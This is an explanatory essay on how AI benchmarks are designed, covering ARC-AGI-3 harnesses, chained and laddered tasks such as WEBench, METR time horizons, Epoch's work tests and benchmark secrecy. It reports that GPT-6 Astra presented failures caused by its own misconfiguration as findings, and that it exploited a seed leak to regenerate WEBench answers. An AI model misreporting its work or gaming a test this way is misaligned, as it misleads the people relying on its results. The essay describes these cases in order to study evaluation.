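The Foundation also had experimental evidence. Researchers built harnesses with access to only three public games, and the Foundation then tested the harnesses on the rest. One, from a team at Duke University, let the model write Python code to search the record of its own moves. This harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of the game tr87, but on bp35 the model scored 0% with and without it.

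The harness helped greatly on tr87 and not at all on bp35, though neither was among the three games the researchers had worked with. These results therefore do not support the Foundation's conclusion that specially built harnesses work on games their makers have seen and fail on others. Difficulty may explain the difference, since half of the people who tried tr87 solved it, but only one in seven solved bp35. The results do show that Opus 4.6 could read the grids and play at least some games well, so its 0% on tr87 without the harness was a poor measure of what it could do.

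OpenAI made a similar complaint in July about how GPT-5.6 Sol was tested. The official set-up deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its earlier moves and short notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the set-up also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI turned on two settings that it offers to all its customers. One keeps the reasoning between moves, and the other summarises old material instead of deleting it.

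The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output, when OpenAI enabled two settings. OpenAI's starting figure is higher than the official 7.8%, presumably because the company ran the easier public games. The main example in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) is cd82, a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with the two settings enabled.

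The Foundation replied that it tests every model in the same way, without any company's special settings, to keep the comparison fair, The Decoder reported. ARC Prize has since changed its testing policy to allow two sets of results. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features designed by the model's developer.

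GPT-6 Astra took the test under both, at several levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before answering.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% for $37,317 | 98.4% for $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% for $48,090 | 98.4% for $19,285 |

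With the Standard harness, more thinking raised the score and lowered the cost, because the model needed fewer moves. With the Provider Adapter, more thinking made almost no difference. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none", 34 points more than with the Standard harness at maximum effort. A model with its reasoning switched off should have little private reasoning to preserve, so the gain may come largely from keeping a better record of the game.

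OpenAI has the better argument about what its model can do. The two settings give the model no hints about ARC-AGI-3, and customers who build agents on the model can use them. People who took the test could remember their plans between moves, so a harness that deletes a model's reasoning makes the comparison with people less fair.

The Foundation's argument is stronger when the purpose is to compare models. Adapters differ from company to company, so a higher score might come from better memory software. But the Standard harness favours models that write good notes for themselves. Claude Fable 5.2 led GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points on that harness in December, but it might not be the better player when both can use their developers' memory features.

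Publishing both scores is sensible as long as people compare scores from the same harness. After the launch of GPT-6 Astra, many reports compared its 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Constantin notes that the fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%.

The boundary between model and harness also moves. The Foundation gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which outside researchers first used as a way to prompt models. OpenAI later trained it into a commercial model, o1. If the next generation of models has good built-in memory, its scores on the Standard harness will reflect something that now counts as outside help.

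### The 2026 competition

Teams compete on their harnesses in ARC Prize, the Foundation's annual contest on the data-science platform Kaggle. Entries must run without internet access on limited hardware, and teams have to publish their code to receive prize money. The 2026 contest had one track for ARC-AGI-2, the older set of grid puzzles, and one for ARC-AGI-3.

The results of 4 December show how much scores have improved on both tests. Faisal reports that four teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Yi-Chia Chen came first with 91.25%, a score that EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) also reports. The winning score a year earlier was 24%. Participation also grew, from the 1,455 teams and 15,154 entries that *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) recorded to 8,466 teams and 98,208 entries across the two tracks.

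Tufa Labs, whose search program had won the preview competition, took first place on ARC-AGI-3 with 72.56%. The $700,000 grand prize for that track remains unclaimed. The winning score is slightly higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's with the Standard harness, even though competitors had far less computing power. The comparison is rough because the contest uses a different set of private games.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another strong entry, which scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3. It runs a compressed version of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-source model. The agent makes a few moves to test an idea about the game, then writes the outcome to a file. The files list the rules it has confirmed, the ideas it has ruled out and scripts it can reuse, and they remain available when the model's working memory is full. The agent learns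 a game much more like a person would than the search programs of 2025 did. The prize for the best paper also went to work on memory, by Alexis Fox, who helped build the Duke harness, and co-authors. They give a model the complete history of a game and let it search that history with code.

Kaggle competition scores are weaker evidence of generalisation than the official scores of general-purpose models. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes the Kaggle systems as purpose-built. Their developers had not seen the private games, but they knew the format, the scoring and 25 sample games, and could design the whole system around them.

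### Explaining the rise

GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 62.7% to 99.9% because of the harness, since the model was the same. The earlier rise, from GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% to GPT-6 Astra's 62.7%, must have had another cause, because both scores came from the Standard harness. The squared ratio makes that rise look steeper than it was, though it was still a large improvement within two months. If each model had completed every level with the same efficiency throughout, GPT-5.6 Sol would have needed about 3.6 times as many moves as people, and GPT-6 Astra about 1.3 times as many.

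One explanation is that models became better at learning unfamiliar things in general. The private games support this, because they differ from the public ones by design and nobody outside the Foundation and a few partners should have seen them. Models from three companies also now do well, so the improvement is less likely to come from a single lucky method. However, a low score on ARC-AGI-3 was never good evidence that a model lacked general ability. GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics, when it scored 7.8%. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* took this contrast as a sign of a strange gap in the model's abilities. OpenAI's experiment suggests that lost memory caused much of the gap.

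Family-specific training could also have raised the scores, because developers have everything they need to do it. The game engine is open source, and ARC Prize says it runs at more than 2,000 frames per second on an ordinary user's machine. The 25 public games provide examples, and the Foundation has released 342 recordings of people playing them. With these, a developer could run the kind of training loop that the Foundation blames for weakening ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, and the engine would detect every win automatically.

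Some competitors certainly trained for the format. Frieder's system never trained on the test games, but one of its selected entries in each track used a model that had been through reinforcement learning, and the system recorded its agents' play for that kind of training. It is unclear whether the leading commercial models were also trained for the format. The Foundation tries to keep specially prepared systems off its official leaderboard, but it can inspect only a harness, not a company's training data. A model trained on thousands of unexplained grid games may have learned what even the private ones tend to contain: objects that work like keys and doors, moves that use up a budget, and a final level that combines everything from the earlier ones.

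The test may also be narrower than its aims. Its games have small grids, few actions and exact rules that never change while the player is thinking. That suits a model that can write rules down and calculate their consequences, as GPT-6 Astra did. Learning a new job is different because people give vague instructions, the situation changes and mistakes can be expensive. The Foundation deliberately chose the simple format to separate reasoning from perception and knowledge, but this makes success in the games weaker evidence of an ability to learn elsewhere.

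The Foundation said of the result that it was "not claiming that it is AGI" (artificial general intelligence), and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that the evidence for that was lacking, according to Constantin. In April, the Foundation had presented the gap between people and models as proof that AGI did not yet exist. The two positions are compatible. If general intelligence includes learning simple games as efficiently as people do, a system that fails at them lacks it, but a system that succeeds may still fail at something else. The test could therefore provide strong evidence only that a system lacks AGI.

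The scores show that current models can work out small, rule-governed games they have not seen before, often in fewer moves than people, but not how much of that skill comes from practice with similar games. Another studio could test this by building games without instructions in a different format, for instance with hidden information or rules that change over time, and giving them to the same models without warning. If a model did as well relative to people on these games as on ARC-AGI-3, practice with grid games would be a poor explanation of its ARC-AGI-3 score.

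The Foundation plans to release a successor, ARC-AGI-4, in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will test whether systems can create new ideas rather than apply known ones. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, describe its subject as open-ended innovation. Such a test will be harder to score. A game engine can detect when a player has finished a level, but there is no comparable automatic check that an idea is both new and good.

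## Testing expert work with chains and families of tasks

The games in ARC-AGI-3 require no specialist knowledge, whereas medicine, law and engineering take years to learn. A person can be good at one part of a profession and poor at another, so a test of expert work has to sample many situations. It also has to cover long jobs, in which an early mistake can spoil everything that follows.

### Why one patient is not enough

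Medical schools faced this problem decades ago. In the traditional clinical examination, a student saw one patient at length and perhaps a few others briefly, so the mark depended heavily on which patients the student happened to get.

In *Medical Problem Solving* (1978), Arthur Elstein, Lee Shulman and Sarah Sprafka studied how doctors worked through simulated cases and found that success on one case poorly predicted success on the next. Medical educators call this case specificity. Later studies often found correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3 between cases. At 0.3, results on one case account for 9% of the variation in results on another. Diagnosis depends on knowledge of the particular disease as well as on general reasoning, so a doctor who recognises a rare heart defect may still miss a common skin condition.

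Making a single case harder doesn't make it a better test of generalisation. Solving a very difficult heart case is good evidence that a student can handle heart cases, but very little evidence that they can handle skin cases.

Harden, Stevenson and colleagues (1975) described an alternative in *Assessment of clinical competence using objective structured examination*. Students move round a series of stations and do a different short task at each, such as taking a patient's history or interpreting a laboratory result. An unlucky choice of patient or a harsh examiner therefore affects only a small part of the mark. Medical schools around the world now use this format, known as the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE).

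Even so, many of these examinations are only moderately reliable. *A systematic review of the reliability of objective structured clinical examination scores* (Brannick, Erol-Korkmaz and Prewett, 2011) combined published figures and found an average reliability across stations of 0.66. A value of 1 would mean that a second, equivalent set of stations would rank the students identically, and examiners often want at least 0.8 before making decisions about someone's career. Examinations with more stations tended to be more reliable.

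### Small error rates in long chains

At some of Harden's stations, students answered questions about what they had found at the previous one. This is a small chained task, in which one step starts from the result of another. Much expert work is chained in this way. An accountant who adds up the year's sales wrongly will file a wrong tax return, even if she makes no other mistakes.

In a long chain of steps, a small error rate per step produces a large error rate overall. A system that completes each step correctly with probability *p* completes a chain of *n* steps correctly with probability *p*ⁿ, assuming the steps are independent and nobody corrects mistakes.

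| Success on each step | Ten steps | Twenty steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% |

The two systems in the table are four points apart on a single step and 46 points apart over twenty, so a chain can separate systems that both score near the top of an ordinary test. Correcting a mistake helps as much as avoiding it. If the 95% system noticed and repaired half of its errors, its success rate per step would be 97.5%, and it would finish 60% of twenty-step chains instead of 36%.

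*R-HORIZON* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) links existing problems into chains. It replaces a number in a maths problem with one calculated from the answer to the previous problem. If the first answer is 12 and the second problem contained 30, the model must now add 18 to its first answer and use the result in place of the 30. A model that gets the first answer right therefore faces the original second problem, so chaining does not make any single problem harder. The model passes only if every answer in the chain is right.

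On problems from the 2025 AIME competition, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 87.3% on single problems to 24.6% on chains of five. If its chance of solving each problem had stayed the same, accuracy would have fallen only to about 51% (0.873⁵ = 0.507), so something about the chain itself must account for the other 26 points. Lu and colleagues found that models spent too much of their reasoning on the first problems and left too little for the later ones.

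That fault is worth knowing about, but it is not a lack of mathematical skill. The five problems are also unrelated, so the chain tests whether a model can keep solving problems accurately more than whether it can handle a long, connected piece of work. Developers can also train for chains. When Lu and colleagues trained a model on chained problems, it improved on chains and also gained 7.5 points on single AIME problems from 2024.

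### Separating slips from missing skill

Suppose a data analysis has ten stages. One system does nine perfectly but cannot do the sixth. Another can do all ten, but gets each one right only 80% of the time. The first system never finishes the analysis, and the second finishes about 11% of the time. Both look incompetent from their final results, though the first needs to learn one technique and the second needs to make fewer mistakes.

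Marking each stage separately helps, but only up to the first mistake. After the first system fails at stage six, its later results are wrong however well it does the remaining stages. School maths examiners deal with this by awarding "error carried forward" marks when a pupil applies the right method to a wrong number. A tester can do the same if the marking program can compute what a stage should produce from a wrong input. Sometimes there is no sensible result, for instance when the system has deleted the column that the next stage needs.

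A more thorough test is to give the system a correct result for stage six and restart it from there. The first system then completes the last four stages, which shows that it lacks one skill rather than five. Repeated attempts also distinguish the two systems, because the first fails at the same stage every time and the second fails at different ones.

With restarts, the tester can also multiply the success rates that the system achieves when it starts each stage from a correct state, and compare the product with its success rate on the uninterrupted chain. If the success rate on the chain is much lower than the product, the length of the work or the system's own earlier mistakes are hurting its performance. If it is higher, the system is probably catching some of its errors.

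Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) separated these causes in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, and at every turn told them which words' numbers to add to a running total. The task required no planning or expert knowledge, yet accuracy per turn fell as the work went on. They then varied the share of mistakes in the record of earlier turns, and models went wrong more often on the next turn when that share was higher. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reasoned before answering largely avoided it.

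The drawback of a restart is that it removes the need to notice that something has gone wrong. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran for the research group Epoch AI. GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was studying, so 22% of the runs could not return any answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A tester who corrected the limit and restarted the experiment would learn whether GPT-6 Astra can analyse good data. Testers also need the result of the uninterrupted task, because only that tests whether GPT-6 Astra would question why a fifth of the runs were empty, as a competent researcher would.

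### Difficulty ladders

Stage scores show where in a task a system fails. A difficulty ladder shows at what level of difficulty it fails, using versions of the task that differ in a single design factor, such as the size of a network or the amount of damage to repair. If a system passes the easier versions and fails the harder ones, the factor that changed is the likely cause.

WEBench, a benchmark from November 2026, tests whether a language model can build, repair or analyse small neural networks by working directly on their weights, the numbers that determine what a network does. *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani, 2026) describes its 210 tasks, which cover ten kinds of operation and are grouped into 56 families, most of them built as ladders. Each task has at least three instances, usually with different networks. The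 main model tested was GPT-6 Astra, which attempted every instance once. It could write its own analysis programs and run a network up to 50 times, but it could not train one.

In one ladder, the model has to merge two image classifiers into a single network of the same size. Half of the recently trained units in each classifier are idle, meaning they do nothing useful on photographs, and the model must work out which units to keep. On the higher rungs, the designers trained the idle units to respond strongly to artificial images, so that they look active. As this training grew stronger over four versions, GPT-6 Astra passed 9 of 9 scored instances, then 7 of 10, 2 of 9 and 2 of 10.

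In the failed attempts, GPT-6 Astra chose units by how active they were on images it had made itself, then tested its merged network on those same images. That approach works until the idle units are trained to mislead it. Two simple rules, of 15 and 30 lines of code, keep the units that the recent training changed most. They succeed in 29 of the 30 attempts on the three misleading versions. A tester who used only the first version on the ladder would have concluded that the model can merge classifiers, and one who used only the last would have concluded that it cannot.

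Many results were similarly sensitive to small changes in the task. GPT-6 Astra failed more than half of the scored instances on 30 tasks in 13 families, but in eight of those families it passed most instances of another version of the same task. Sometimes the only difference was that the version it passed had a pass mark of 65% instead of 70%, or required it to undo half a round of bad training instead of a full round.

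### What the WEBench ladders found

GPT-6 Astra passed 1,218 of the 1,461 scored instances, or 83%. Six families accounted for 146 of the 243 failures, and 35 families had none. The pattern of results along the ladders is more informative than the overall pass rate.

| Kind of family | Families with a ladder | Average pass rate, easiest rung | Average pass rate, hardest rung |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program wrote the weights | 21 | 100% | 100% |
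| The network learned its weights, but the answer does not depend on unseen data | 6 | 100% | 84% |
| The network learned its weights, and the answer depends on unseen data | 20 | 78% | 55% |

The model was therefore excellent when it could calculate the answer from what it had, even with rarely used types of network, but much less reliable when a network had to work on photographs the model could not see. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani added rungs until the pass rate fell or they ran out of versions to build, so the table shows where performance declined but is not a statistical test of the decline.

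The same procedure makes the 83% hard to interpret on its own. A designer who adds three more rungs above the point where a model fails will lower the model's average without learning anything new about it. The average also depends on which families are included. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani calculated the uncertainty by resampling whole families, because instances from one family resemble each other, and got a range of 75% to 91%. Treating all 1,461 instances as independent would give a range of about 81% to 85%, which is far too narrow.

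A failure on an expert task can also mean that the task is impossible. WEBench therefore counts a failure only if somebody has demonstrated a solution that obeys the rules. This excluded 149 failures, which would have lowered the pass rate to 76%. For a pass to count, the designers must check that simple standard methods fail, that a guess has less than a 1% chance of success, and that the files do not give away the answer.

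The last check proved necessary. In early versions of five families, a random-number generator had set the networks' starting weights, and training had left some of them unchanged. GPT-6 Astra tried to recover the generator's seed from the unchanged weights on 25 instances and succeeded on 15, which let it regenerate the original weights. This took considerable expertise, but not the kind the tasks were meant to test. After the designers rebuilt one affected task, its passes fell from four out of five to none.

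A further experiment shows how to tell missing information from missing skill. GPT-6 Astra had to rewrite the last layer of a classifier of 20 pet breeds so that it would recognise ten pairs of similar breeds instead. It averaged the weights for the two breeds in each pair, or nearly so, and failed on all ten networks. Averaging is wrong because a photograph shows only one of the two breeds. When the task also stated that the numbers entering the layer are never negative, the model worked out that it should take the larger of each pair of weights, which succeeded on eight of the ten networks. It had been able to do the task but had missed a fact the solution depended on.

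The model also often failed to check its work. In the family with the most failures, it had to undo faulty training. It chose the size of the repair by judgement on all 43 scored instances, never ran a repaired network and failed 31 times. Across all tasks that depended on unseen data, it failed 41% of instances where it never ran a network and 20% where it did. The two groups contained different tasks, so the comparison does not prove that running a network would have helped.

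Such limits can move quickly. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani tested seven more models on three instances of each of ten of the tasks. GPT-6 Astra had passed 13 of these 30 instances. GPT-6.2 Astra passed 29, Claude Fable 5.2 passed 23 and Gemini 4 Neon passed 18. However, the researchers had picked the instances on which GPT-6 Astra did worst, so its score is partly bad luck, and it might well have passed more on a second attempt. The gap between the two Astra models would probably be smaller on a fresh sample, but luck is unlikely to explain all of it, since GPT-6.2 Astra solved 16 of the 17 instances that GPT-6 Astra had failed.

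### Human time as a common scale

Each WEBench ladder has its own units, such as rounds of faulty training or the number of missing colour values, so rungs on different ladders cannot be compared. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, puts different kinds of task on a single scale by measuring how long each takes a skilled person.

METR's first time-horizon study (2025) used 170 tasks, mostly in software, that ranged from a few seconds to many hours of human work. It grouped closely related tasks into families and weighted each task by 1 ÷ √*n*, where *n* is the number of tasks in its family. A family of nine tasks therefore has a total weight of 9 × ⅓ = 3, compared with 1 for a standalone task. This is a compromise between weighting every task equally, which would let the largest families dominate, and weighting every family equally, which would ignore the extra evidence from the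 larger ones.

METR then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. Its formula can be written as

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*β*),

where *t* is the time a person needs and *β* describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon *h* is the length at which the model succeeds half the time. Suppose a model has a horizon of four hours and *β* is 1. It would then complete 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. A buyer who needs work done correctly four times out of five should therefore think of this model as having a horizon of one hour.

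The 2025 study found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR enlarged the set to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. A month later METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, with a range of 6 to 98 hours, and warned that the estimate was extremely noisy because the model was close to saturating the tasks. The upper limit was so high because the set lacked tasks hard enough for the model to fail. Stronger models will make this problem worse unless METR finds longer tasks and people to time on them.

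METR also cautions that a horizon of 14.5 hours describes how much human work a task involves, not how long a model can work alone. The model may finish the task in minutes. The horizon does not apply to every profession, since most of the tasks involve software and a program can mark them. Two tasks that take a person eight hours may also demand entirely different knowledge, so placing all the tasks on one scale does not remove case specificity.

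### One task from each family

With a limited budget, a designer can set many tasks from a few families or a few tasks from many. *AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes the second approach to its limit, with a single task from each of 24 families. The families include rebooking a disrupted train journey, matching invoices and repairing software. Zhu, Wang and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

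Every model attempted each task with the correct information from the start, and again with an out-of-date detail that the system corrected partway through. Twelve of the tasks involve an operation that changes something, such as a booking or a refund. The models attempted these twice more with an unclear reply to the first call of that operation, once when the operation had worked and once when it had not. This makes 24 + 24 + 12 + 12 = 72 attempts per model and 1,080 in total.

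The paired versions are the best part of the design. On the twelve tasks with an operation, models succeeded in 70 of 180 ordinary attempts. When the reply was unclear but the operation had worked, they succeeded in 67. When it had not worked, they succeeded in only 14. A tester who used only the version where the operation had worked would have concluded that unclear replies hardly mattered. Many models seem to have carried on as if the booking or refund had gone through, which was right only in that version. In 235 of the 310 attempts that reached an unclear reply, the model neither managed to check the result nor successfully repeated the operation. Like GPT-6 Astra with its repaired networks, these models often moved on without finding out whether their last step had worked.

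Of 360 pairs of attempts, 52 went from success to failure with the correction partway through, and 20 went from failure to success. Some of these changes must be luck, because a model can pass a task on one try and fail it on the next. Luck alone should produce about as many changes in each direction, so the imbalance suggests that the corrections did harm. No model repeated a task under the same conditions, however, so the results can't show how much of any one model's change was chance.

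Zhu and colleagues describe their results as 1,080 attempts at 24 tasks, "not 1,080 independent problems". They say that the benchmark does not measure consistency, and they make no claims about abilities beyond the families they list. The two best models completed 22 of the 24 ordinary tasks and three models completed none, a difference too large to be luck. But the evidence about any single family is thin. A model that fails the rail journey may be bad at travel planning, or it may have failed because of one detail of that journey.

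Other designers put more tasks in each family. *Socratic Skill Learning* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces SkillTransferBench, which has 35 families of 5 to 17 cases each. It tests whether instructions that a model writes while practising one case help on other cases in the same family. Every family counts equally regardless of its size, and most of the main results come from three repeats. Such a benchmark can show that a model is good at one family and poor at another, which AGIBenchmark can only suggest.

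### A test on Epoch AI's own work

Benchmarks with many small tasks still leave out much of what professionals do, such as deciding what is worth investigating or judging whether a chart is clear. Epoch AI tried to test such work by giving models tasks its own staff do. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the first round, from October 2026, in which six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, roughly the information a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task without human help.

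The score is the share of requirements the work met, using the list Epoch would use to judge an employee. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each. Hong and colleagues stress that this is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if a person had submitted it. A score of 65% also doesn't mean that 65% of the job is done, because the models may have met the easier requirements. For example, they could suggest promising research topics but struggled to turn them into experiments someone could carry out.

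A model can earn high partial marks and still leave many cases unfinished. On SkillTransferBench, a model without any written instructions passed 72.3% of the checks on average but passed every check on only 32.5% of the cases. A client who has to find and repair the faulty part of a model's work may save little time by using it. Partial marks do show where the faults are, as stage scores do for a chain, so a good benchmark report gives both figures.

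In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported another round of tests with newer models. None of the six met the standard for employees, not even the two that lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number.

A lead on the index therefore does not mean that a model can take over a job. Automatically marked benchmarks give little weight to taste or judgement, and in the October round Hong and colleagues found that models did worse on open-ended tasks that needed judgement than on clearly defined ones such as coding. A buyer who wants a research assistant would do better to look at tests that include such open-ended tasks than at the index.

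Having so few tasks gives much weaker evidence about which model is better at real work. If 11 tasks count equally, and one model does almost perfectly on a task that another almost completely fails, that task alone puts about nine points between their averages. When models attempt each task only once, luck also affects the scores, because one poor choice early in an experiment can spoil everything after it. People also have to mark the work by hand, and two careful editors can disagree about whether a chart is cluttered.

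The tasks also come from one organisation, Epoch, which studies AI. A model's charts about data centres show very little about whether it can do a hospital pharmacist's work. Repeating Epoch's tasks would show how much a model's score depends on luck, but measuring how well it does outside Epoch would require tasks from other workplaces.

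## Withholding, refreshing and randomising the tasks

Tasks from new workplaces measure how well a model generalises only if its developer has not trained it on them. The benchmark's designer therefore has to decide what developers may see before the test and limit what they can learn from it afterwards.

### Withholding whole families

Suppose a designer has written 20 families of ten tasks each and wants to keep half of the tasks secret. She could publish five tasks from every family, or publish ten whole families and withhold the other ten. Only the second option keeps some kinds of problem hidden from developers.

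Suppose a model solves 50% of the tasks in every family. Its developer then trains it on tasks similar to the published ones, and its success rate rises to 90% in the practised families and 55% in the others. If every family has both published and secret tasks, the model scores 90% on the secret ones. If the secret tasks come from ten withheld families instead, it scores 55%. The 90% is a fair estimate for new tasks of familiar kinds, but it doesn't show how little the training helped elsewhere. Tam and colleagues found that ReTool improved far more on practised puzzle families than on withheld ones.

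The withheld task families also have to be different enough from the published ones. Withholding sums in base seven achieves little if sums in base eight are published, because both require almost the same skill.

*ARC-AGI-3* describes a benchmark of 135 games, of which 25 are public, 55 are "semi-private" and 55 are fully private. That is more than four private games for each public one, whereas ARC-AGI-2 had roughly ten public puzzles for each private one because its public set was meant as training material. The public games of ARC-AGI-3 only demonstrate the format, and the private ones use a wider range of mechanics, with little overlap. The designers identify each game by a four-character code and keep its name secret, since the name could give away the goal.

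The private games are also harder than the public ones so, as with P-ARC, a fall in score between the two sets reflects the added difficulty as well as any failure to generalise. To measure the generalisation gap alone, the designers would need some private games that people find exactly as hard as the public ones.

### What each method leaks

| Method | What developers can learn | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
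| A secret set on the tester's own machines | Their scores and whatever the tester publishes | Developers must hand over their systems, and outsiders cannot check the tasks |
| A secret set that the tester sends to the developer's interface | Every question, if the developer keeps logs | Each use may spoil the set |
| Regularly refreshed questions | All the old questions, and so the usual kinds | Somebody has to keep writing and checking new ones |
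| Random draws from a large secret pool | The tasks drawn so far | Scores depend partly on the luck of the draw |

ARC-AGI-3 uses two of these methods, so it has two private sets. Kaggle entries run offline, so the organisers can test them on the fully private games without sending those games to anyone. Commercial models run on their developers' computers, so the Foundation tests them on the semi-private games and accepts a small risk of leakage.

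That risk is greater for AI benchmarks than for human exams. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, makes this comparison using the SAT, the American university entrance test. A pupil remembers few of the questions, but a tester who uses a model through its developer's interface has to send the full text of every question, which the developer could store and later train on. A log of an ARC-AGI-3 game would be even more useful for training, because it would also show how the game responded to each move.

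Refreshing the questions makes old logs less useful. According to Truong, Wang and colleagues in *Strategic Evaluation*, the language-model benchmark LiveBench updates its tasks monthly from recent sources. A model cannot have memorised the answer to a question about something that happened after its training. But if the kinds of question stay the same from month to month, a developer can still train on thousands of similar questions.

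New questions may also be harder or easier than the old ones, so a model tested in March may look worse than one tested in February even if it is just as good. Testers can deal with this by rerunning the older models on the new questions, at extra cost. Adding good material is also slow. HELM, a collection run by Stanford, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers were producing hundreds a year.

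Testers who cannot keep their tasks unfamiliar can instead give every model the same preparation, but the scores then measure only how well models do on kinds of task they have practised.

### Questions that nobody has answered

Another way to prevent answers from leaking is to ask questions that have no known answers. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, introduce a benchmark of 68 mathematical problems associated with Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. Bloom chose them from 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check the proof. In the first tests, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%).

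This benchmark needs no secrecy, because there was no answer key to steal and anyone can read the questions and check a proof. It becomes less useful as problems are solved, though, because future models may learn the proofs from the web. Epoch AI, which runs it, reports that people or AI systems have since solved 17 of the problems. By late October, every model it had tested had a published knowledge cutoff earlier than any of those solutions.

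The method suits mathematics because a computer can check an answer that nobody has seen before. It would be much harder to use for Epoch's graphic design tasks. The method also lets developers prepare for the 68 problems, so a solution shows that a model can do new mathematics, but not that it can handle an unexpected kind of task.

### Why a fixed test neglects other abilities

*Strategic Evaluation* analyses secrecy as a game between a tester and a developer. The tester wants a model that does well on all the tasks that matter to society, weighted by importance, but knows only some of those tasks. The developer wants a high score. The tester announces how it will choose and score tasks, the developer builds a model, and then the tester runs the test.

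Suppose a developer divides a fixed training budget among four equally important skills, and a model's score on each skill is the square root of that skill's share of the budget. If each skill gets a quarter, the model scores √0.25 = 50% on each. But if the published test covers only two of the skills, the developer gets the highest test score by giving half of the budget to each of those two. This raises the test score from 50% to √0.5 = 71%, but the model scores zero on the untested skills, so its average over all four falls from 50% to 35%.

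A fixed published test gives the developer no reason to improve the model at anything else, because nothing else affects the score. Truong and colleagues prove that for any scoring rule such a test uses, there is some set of tasks and weights for which the developer's best choice is not the best for society. But not every fixed test does harm. If the untested tasks need the same skills as the tested ones, training for the test will improve performance on both.

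### What a random draw changes

Suppose instead that the tester will secretly draw one skill, and the developer thinks all four are equally likely. The developer now does best by giving each skill a quarter of the budget, which is also best for society.

The tester doesn't need tasks for all four skills. If it has tasks for only two but the developer doesn't know which, the developer still has to prepare for all four. If the developer does know which two, it will still put half of its budget into each, even if the tester draws one of them at random. The benefit comes from the developer's uncertainty about what is in the pool, so a secret fixed set can have the same effect the first time it is used.

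The method works less well if the developer's expectations don't match what matters to society. Truong and colleagues measure the mismatch by adding up the differences between the two sets of probabilities and halving the total, which gives the total variation distance, TV. Society's loss compared with the best possible model, which they call regret, is then at most

4*B* × TV,

where *B* is the most that a change of model can alter the score on any single task.

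In the example, the developer might expect the four skills with probabilities of 30%, 30%, 20% and 20% instead of 25% each. The differences add up to 20 percentage points, and TV is half that, or 0.1. With *B* at 100 points, the loss can be at most 40 points. The actual loss is only about one point, because the developer still trains all four skills. The formula therefore limits the worst-case loss but is a poor predictor of the actual loss.

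### How the advantage shrinks

Each published result tells developers more about the kinds of task the tester uses. Let *F* be the number of tasks that matter and *m* the number of draws the developer has observed. Truong and colleagues assume that the developer starts with accurate beliefs and gives them as much weight as *F* observations. After *m* draws, its new belief is a mixture:

*F* ÷ (*m* + *F*) × the original belief + *m* ÷ (*m* + *F*) × the observed frequencies.

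The belief can therefore have moved away from society's priorities by at most *m* ÷ (*m* + *F*), and putting this into the earlier formula limits the regret to

4*B* × *m* ÷ (*m* + *F*).

With 400 tasks, the limit rises as follows.

| Draws observed | Limit on regret |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10*B* |
| 50 | 0.44*B* |
| 100 | 0.80*B* |
| 133 | 1.00*B* |
| 200 | 1.33*B* |

Regret can never exceed *B*, because changing the model never alters a score by more than *B*. The formula is therefore informative only while 4*m* is less than *m* + *F*, that is, while *m* is below *F* ÷ 3. A slightly tighter proof replaces the 4 with a 2, which keeps the limit informative until *m* reaches *F*.

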